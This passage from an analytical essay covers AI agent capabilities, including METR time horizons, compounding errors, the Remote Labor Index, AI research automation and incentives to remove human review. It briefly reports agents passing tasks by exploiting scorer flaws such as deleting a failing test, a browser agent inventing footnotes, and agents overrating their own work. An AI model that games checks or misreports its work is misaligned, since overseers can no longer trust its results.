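*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average, rather than on every goal, which fits the experiment above. For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi proves a result that is weaker than Cifuentes's but closer to ordinary work. If an agent does well on tasks that involve predicting its own observations, its memory must distinguish between pasts that lead to clearly different futures, though the true probabilities behind those observations may remain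 unrecoverable. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

### Knowledge in pieces

Real agents tend to be good at some things and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web tasks, where success often depends on a single step, such as logging in, picking the right version of a product or submitting the checkout form. An agent with an accurate model of those steps can succeed regularly even if its model of the rest of the site is completely wrong.

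Lu and colleagues consider agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit at some depth. This weakens the most striking reading of Theorem 1, that even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The row in the table for a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 1,001 may therefore describe few agents that anyone will build. However, the agents in the proof are badly equipped for ordered goals because they have no record of which sub-goals they have already achieved. Agents with a memory might do better.

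Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time instead of seeking a guarantee for the whole environment. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on how often the lift door opens, its estimate of that probability must be accurate, even if its other estimates are wrong. Part of the remaining error shrinks as the goals get deeper, and the rest shrinks only as the failure rate falls. The checking procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm an agent's estimate only for something people have already measured.

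### Where prediction works and where it fails

Predictions are unusually easy to score. The next frame of a video shows whether a prediction was right, just as the next word does in pretraining text. If Wei and Karpathy are right about verifiability, AI should get good at prediction early in areas where people have recorded a lot of data.

Some results fit this. Richens and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures proteins form with other molecules, as a system that solves prediction problems in a field people can't yet fully model. Video prediction has benefited from the huge supply of recordings on the internet, since nobody had to label the actions in them.

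Recordings show only the results of actions people actually took. Cooking videos used to train a model will show thousands of cooks lifting a pan by its handle and hardly any grabbing the hot rim. As Zhu explains, a predictor that doesn't take the next action as an input in effect averages over the behaviour in its data, which limits its use for planning. Developers can add recordings that include a robot's commands, but these are scarce and expensive. Pretraining on text likewise doesn't guarantee that a language model will make reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long chains of events.

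Simulators handle some tasks very well, but accurate simulation is hard when many kinds of object touch one another or when people are involved. Skills that a robot learns in a simulator may then fail on the real machine, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

It isn't obvious how to evaluate a world model. Realistic-looking video is weak evidence that a model is ready for planning, because a model could render every leaf on a tree correctly and still be wrong about whether a gripper will drop a cup. A much cruder model that gets the cup right would be more useful to a robot. Zhu considers evaluation a fundamental challenge for this reason, and points out that small errors in the situations an agent reaches can matter more than large errors elsewhere.

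### Prediction without agents

Theorem 1 implies that, under its assumptions, no system can be generally competent at multi-step goals in a domain before it contains accurate predictive information about that domain. The two can still develop at the same time, since training a system to act may produce that information.

In some domains, agents will probably have to learn partly by acting, only as fast as the environment allows. Richens and colleagues expect this where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance.

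A world model doesn't need to be an agent. AlphaFold 3 outputs a structure and stops, and a video predictor can learn from recordings without taking an action. Karnofsky's two-line program, which prints the predicted result of a hypothetical action, would be only a world model. Yoshua Bengio similarly tries to keep a world model separate from action in his "Scientist AI" proposal. Good prediction therefore isn't evidence that a system is already an agent, and developers can sell forecasts for a person to act on.

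For most jobs, though, the limit on the order of automation is weaker than it sounds, because a job rarely requires general competence. An agent that books business trips needs accurate predictions about searches, fares and payment forms. It might handle thousands of ordinary trips without a usable model of what happens when an airline goes bankrupt, and its owner might not discover this gap until an airline did go bankrupt.

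## Carrying out multi-step plans

An agent that accurately predicts fares and how payment forms work still has to book the trip. It may plan poorly, for example by leaving only forty minutes to change planes at a large airport. It may also make a mistake while carrying out a good plan, such as typing the wrong date into a form. If the fare sells out during payment, the agent has to detect this and find another flight, or the traveller won't have a ticket.

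### Planning, execution and recovery

Planning is working out a sequence of steps, execution is taking them, and recovery is putting things right when a step fails. A plan is text, so a language model can produce one in a single answer and a person can correct it before anything happens. Claude Code's plan mode works this way. Execution depends on many small actions in a row, most of which nobody reviews. To recover, an agent has to notice that something has gone wrong, find the cause, and undo the damage or work around it.

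METR observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the observation helps explain why task length became a popular measure of what agents can do. Most tests score only the finished result, so it is often unclear whether an agent failed at planning, execution or recovery.

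### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

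An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can do tasks ten times as long with the same overall success rate. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% is hardly noticeable on single steps, but it takes the agent from failing most 100-step tasks to completing about nine in ten.

Real agents depart from this formula, mainly because they can recover from mistakes. If the 99% agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming suits recovery well because tests reveal many mistakes and the agent can restore the old version of a file. Recovery is much harder when an action can't be undone, such as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket.

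Agents aren't always good at spotting their own mistakes. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that agents doing freelance projects tended to overrate their own work. Results improved when the researchers added a separate "critic" agent, which opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared them with the client's brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

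The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. An agent that misreads the request can take every later step correctly and still fail, while one that knows how to do a task will probably succeed every time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task, and if each run were a coin toss, the agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

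### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR estimates it as follows:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours.
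2. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, with tools and a limit on how much text it can process.
3. It checks the runs for cheating and corrects their scores where necessary.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A two-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

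METR also requires a task to be a coherent whole. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, because many people could divide up the problems. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The steps in its long tasks therefore usually depend on one another, which makes the tasks agentic, unlike translating a long book.

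The results have risen very fast. Most of the series below comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), and the last value comes from METR.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
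| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 (date METR added it) | at least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate the horizon grows by a factor of 8 in a year, compared with about 3.3 at the earlier rate.

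In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

### How far to trust the numbers

The trend is more certain than any single value. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this series' task set. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set contains few very long tasks, and that researchers more often had to guess how long those would take a person.

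*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then correspond to a true one of about 5 hours or about 28.

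The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

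Scoring also requires judgement. An agent may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, as in the earlier example of deleting the failing test. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, and several people decide how to score the suspicious ones. Because there are few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

The tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the quality of their work as a whole rather than using an automatic test. The professionals who provided the human times knew little about each project beforehand, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task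 much sooner.

In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

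### Succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably

Few employers would hand over a task that an agent gets wrong half the time, unless the result is quick to check. The 80% horizon is more relevant to most employers. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes for 80%.

A simple model of compounding errors predicts a smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its success rate on a task of length *t* would be 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. That rate is 80% when *t* is 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be about 93 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon is 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon.

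The ratio was also below 32% for earlier models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 25 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes on an older set of tasks, or 18%. For OpenAI's o3, they were 20 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes, or 22%.

The next table compares the constant-failure prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 with a curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through the model's two published horizons.

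| Human time for the task | Success rate if failure is equally likely each minute | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |

The agent does worse on short tasks than the constant-failure model predicts, and better on long ones. This could be partly because a long task gives an agent more time to find and repair its mistakes, but that doesn't explain why the agent fails at so many short tasks.

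A likelier explanation is that the agent cannot do some tasks, whatever their length. Suppose it always fails at 15% of tasks and has the same chance of failing in each minute of the others. Its 80% horizon would then be about 11% of its 50% horizon, close to the measured 9%. GPT-5's results also fit this explanation, because it always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

If this is right, making an agent more accurate at each step won't be enough to make it reliable. Developers would also have to find the kinds of task it can't do and fix those weaknesses one by one. An employer who knew which tasks these were could assign them to people and rely on the agent for the rest, but they are hard to identify in advance.

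The 9% may also be partly due to chance. The 27-minute estimate falls inside the range where Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with length, so a small change in the success rate there could change the 80% horizon a lot. The 80% horizon has since risen to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A 99% horizon matters for work such as paying invoices, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

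### Outside software

Software has led partly because its results are easy to verify. METR has also estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Using a computer through its screen is one of AI agents' weak areas. An agent doing this takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and takes another screenshot. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons for such tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline numbers. A five-hour horizon in software would correspond to 3 to 7.5 minutes of computer use. Both horizons were growing at about the same rate, so computer use could stay several years behind software and still improve quickly.

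Epoch AI's article describes how one staff member tried in early 2026 to hand over three tasks from his job to AI. The one he expected to be "boring grunt work" was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which usually took him about two hours.

Claude, working through a browser extension, clicked the File menu and reported that no window had opened, although one had. It then had trouble selecting the whole document and began copying it one block at a time. After a restart, it tried to read the article from a series of screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but left out some footnotes and invented the others. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

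The agents failed mostly at carrying out the steps and recovering from mistakes. They failed to select text and to notice that the footnotes were wrong. Planning the task is easy, since most office workers could write down the steps. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

For one of his other two tasks, he asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model. It produced a working site, but the model's predictions were badly wrong and some features were missing. For the other, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

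He found writing articles easier than building the website, but he expected AI to master building the website first. This is one person's trial of each task with models that companies have since replaced, so it is better evidence of where agents struggled then than of what they can do now.

The Remote Labor Index tests a much larger sample of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of at least 25 hours per project. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human judges compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at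 least as good.

When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety has since reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That is a sixfold increase in less than a year, but the best agent still fails on about five projects in six. Some of the increase comes from running the newer models in stronger harnesses, with a critic agent, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

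One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D model to discover this. An automated judge that the researchers had tuned on earlier AI models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% instead of 8.3%. It ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could still help to track progress.

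On this index, AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons don't fit this kind of work. The agents still couldn't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Mertens and colleagues found that success rates in written work declined only slowly with task length. Since length seems to predict difficulty best within software, METR's horizons should not be used to predict when AI will be able to do office work in general.

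Even the freelance projects are simpler than a job, because someone has already found the client, agreed the brief and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession.

### AI research as a test within one occupation

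AI research includes well-defined programming tasks, long experiments and decisions about which ideas are worth trying, so it can be used to compare different tasks within one occupation. Companies also have strong reasons to automate it. Much of the evidence about its automation comes from those companies, and outsiders can rarely check it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's own measurements, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The claim is therefore mainly about carrying out research tasks, with people choosing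 the work and often intervening.

OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration*, gives success rates without human help. From March to October, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and OpenAI give these figures for particular kinds of work:

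| Kind of work | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents did far better at watching a training run than at starting one. They did worst at a kind of programming, so software's general lead doesn't extend to every task that involves code. These comparisons are rough because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

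Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work inside the companies. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and general capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this difference comes from how the two sources measure human time. METR's professionals started with little knowledge of each project, and Naam says an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. But even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark-based estimates three or four times too long. The messiness of real work probably explains much of the remaining difference, though the companies' own estimates of task length could also be wrong.

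Naam made little use of data from Anthropic because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. But METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Much of AI's contribution came from augmentation, with researchers using it as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's models improving only about twice as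 fast.

METR's explanation is also open to dispute. Naam notes that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

METR has also tested agents directly on a research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete publicly to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised record. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains from two older models were random noise.

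METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that don't work. It then calculated the budget below which an agent would achieve more improvement than a person. That threshold ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Agents could find some cheap improvements, but they fell behind people when the budget allowed for a longer search. The human costs are very uncertain, because METR based them on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates.

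The contest uses a clock to measure whether an idea worked. METR's November update included a task with no such measure, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

OpenAI's researchers say that people there also still mostly choose what to work on. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that researchers in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed certain solutions with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Another believed he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that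 would last.

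## The commercial argument for building agents

OpenAI's researchers still choose most of what its agents work on, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The usual explanation for aims like this is that agents will earn more than tools. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers want outcomes more than they want advice.
2. A person who has to approve the work limits how fast and how much a system can do.
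3. Firms that remove this limit outcompete firms that keep it.
4. Developers will therefore make agents a central target.

Gwern makes most of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People don't want good advice about which route to drive, he writes. They want to be at their destination without driving. An investor would likewise rather have the profit than a tip about which share to hold for a few microseconds. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, but he thinks the pressure will always be there. (Whether constant pressure makes full automation inevitable is a further question.)

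Chan and colleagues give two reasons why more agentic systems should be more profitable. Such systems need less human intervention, so they can do the same work more cheaply. They can also find solutions nobody would have thought of, because nobody specifies how they should reach the goal. Chan and colleagues' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to many people watching. But AlphaGo chose its moves and a member of DeepMind's team placed the stones on the board, so the example shows the value of searching widely, which a tool can also do.

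Carlsmith argues that AI systems will be severely restricted in what they can do if they can't choose actions by their likely outcomes. Selling a profitable product, running a good experiment and winning an election all involve such choices, often with little room for trial and error. He estimated an 80% chance of strong incentives to build agentic planners, assuming that building them becomes possible and affordable by 2070.

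Carlsmith's 80% figure covers only planners that outperform the best humans at some powerful kind of work, such as scientific research or hacking, and that have an accurate picture of what gaining power would let them do. A program that books flights wouldn't count. Carlsmith also uses "incentive" broadly. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, he says, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. So the 80% includes cases where customers don't care whether they get an agent, but agents are the cheapest way to get the work done.

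### When customers want advice

Google Maps has been popular for years with people who drive themselves, so advice can sell. This doesn't refute Gwern's claim, because most of those people couldn't have bought a car that drove them instead. A test of the claim would have to offer the same customers a product that advises them and one that acts for them, at similar prices and quality.

Some customers, though, want advice rather than action. Someone choosing a school for a child may want help comparing the options, but would be alarmed if an agent enrolled the child. A program that hands in the homework doesn't help a student who wants to understand a proof. Explanations were the most common output in Anthropic's records of chat and Cowork, which suggests that demand for advice is large. But people may also ask for explanations because they don't yet trust the system to act.

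Other customers need a person who can be held responsible. An auditor's signature on a company's accounts is part of what the company pays for, because the auditor can lose a licence or face a lawsuit if the accounts are wrong. AI could do most of the work behind the signature, but an audit without the auditor would be worth less to the company.

Customers can also want an outcome without wanting an agent. A program that produces one answer and stops is enough to translate a letter. It is also enough for two of Carlsmith's other examples, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond. The first premise therefore supports building agents only where the outcome requires a series of actions that depend on one another, as booking a trip or repairing a large program does.

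### The reviewer as the slowest step

The second premise rests on Amdahl's law, which gives the benefit of speeding up part of a process. If a person's review takes a share *r* of the original time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *s*)

times faster. Suppose a firm takes ten hours to produce a report: eight for research and writing, and two for a manager's review. AI that works ten times faster cuts the eight hours to 48 minutes. The report now takes 2.8 hours, so the process is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the two hours of review would remain, and the firm could never go more than five times faster than before.

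The next table shows what the same firm would gain by dropping the review.

| Speed of AI's part | Time with review | Time without review | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 6 hours | 4 hours | 1.5 times |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 3.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 2 hours 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 times |

As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, and firms are more tempted to drop it. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is much cheaper or quicker.

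Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, the firm could at most double its trading speed, however much its software improved. That would be crippling against rivals with no overseer. Failures are also harder to stop when no people are in the loop. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software caused ruinous losses in 2012.

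Most work doesn't depend on speed the way trading does. The firm's clients may not care whether a report takes five minutes or two hours, so what matters is how many hours of work the firm pays for. Before AI, a 40-hour working week produced four reports. If agents write the drafts in the background and the manager only reviews them, the same 40 hours are enough for twenty. That is again five times as many, but here the firm can double its output by hiring a second reviewer. In such work, human review limits output *per worker*, and the firm can decide whether the review is worth its cost.

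People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did well by choosing between the suggestions of several programs. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Human players now mostly help by preparing openings. Chess is unusually well suited to programs working alone, because the program sees everything relevant and the result is beyond dispute. In other work, a person may know something the program doesn't. A manager reviewing a report, for example, may know that the client has just changed its plans.

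### A company that doubled its code

One company provides a fairly direct test of what happens when AI produces work faster than people can review it. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by how many of each engineer's pull requests (proposed code changes) were merged into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

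How much of the increase AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

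The total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company's response was much as Gwern would predict:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew much larger, and human reviewers continued to approve about half of them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that measure misses faults nobody has found yet and code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

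This supports the claim that people become the bottleneck, and that at least one firm will respond by giving some of their work to AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether such firms beat their competitors. The study has no figures for sales or profits. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on how much its developers could use. He and his colleagues regard the results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

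### How much of the code reaches users

More code is only useful to a business if it leads to something customers want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI tools beyond writing code to later stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

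The study looked at three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. Using all three raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that people can install) by only 30%.

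Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. The data fit an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to zero.

A simplified version with a single stage shows what 0.25 implies. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort spent on turning it into a product, both set at 1 to begin with. If the two carry equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

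(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount of code would add almost nothing more.

A bottleneck like this reduces the return on AI now but increases the reward for automating the remaining human stages. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would raise the pressure to automate them. Demirer told MIT Sloan, the business school where he works, that AI tools can relieve such constraints where a process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much of the work after writing code does depend on that knowledge, for example deciding whether a new feature will annoy an important customer.

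The last bottleneck may be outside the firm. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown in three of the four large app marketplaces studied, which include Apple's and Google's, and has hardly changed in the other. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. If the limit is how many apps people want to use, replacing every human reviewer with an agent wouldn't remove it. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where the results could be better.

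### Errors, liability and running costs

Removing a person saves money only if the agent's mistakes don't cost more than the person did. The earlier calculation of checking time showed that slow checks or a few expensive failures can cancel the savings from a fairly reliable system. Chan and colleagues accept that failures could deter firms from adopting more agentic systems, but they consider this a weak barrier compared with the hype and the money already invested. The history of faulty AI products gives them some support, though it is better evidence that firms will try agents than that they will keep using ones that lose money.

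The law may make firms pay for these mistakes. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, discuss the case of Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. The airline was still liable. The chatbot had only given advice, so choosing a tool over an agent doesn't by itself protect a firm from liability. But an agent can increase what the firm owes because it acts on its errors, possibly many times before anyone checks.

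Desai and Riedl cite two examples with very different results. The head of a company that the New York Times profiled in April 2026 used AI to set up an online shop, produce advertisements and deal with customers. When the AI quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing the system to prevent more errors. Anthropic had less success when it let Claude run a small shop in its office. Customers persuaded Claude to sell at a loss, and it began stocking a snack fridge with tungsten cubes. These are anecdotes, and the office shop was a 2025 experiment with an older model, but they suggest that a business can absorb an AI's mistakes if someone is watching for them.

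Running costs can also reduce the gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output rose much less, so the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold, to about $19. That is still less than most software engineers earn in an hour. If the additional pull requests were worth having, the cost of the AI didn't cancel out their value.

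Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But better models may need more computing power, and people tend to use more of something as it gets cheaper, so a firm's total bill could still rise.

### How much autonomy is enough

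A firm can limit what an agent does without approving every action. Trading firms let programs buy and sell without human approval, but they tightly restrict what the programs may do, for example by capping how much one can buy. Amdahl's law helps explain why this works. Human approval would add time to every trade, whereas a person sets a cap once and enforcing it then takes almost no time.

Limits of this kind work best when someone can list the dangerous actions in advance. A company could stop an AI manager from spending more than £5,000, but it would struggle to write a rule against demoralising the staff. In work like that, a person may have to judge cases as they come up, which brings back the delay.

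Coding tools give a rough idea of how much value each degree of autonomy adds. Autocomplete is a tool rather than an agent, because the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three experiments in which companies gave autocomplete to a random selection of their developers. The experiments covered 4,867 developers in all, and those with access completed 26% more tasks, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

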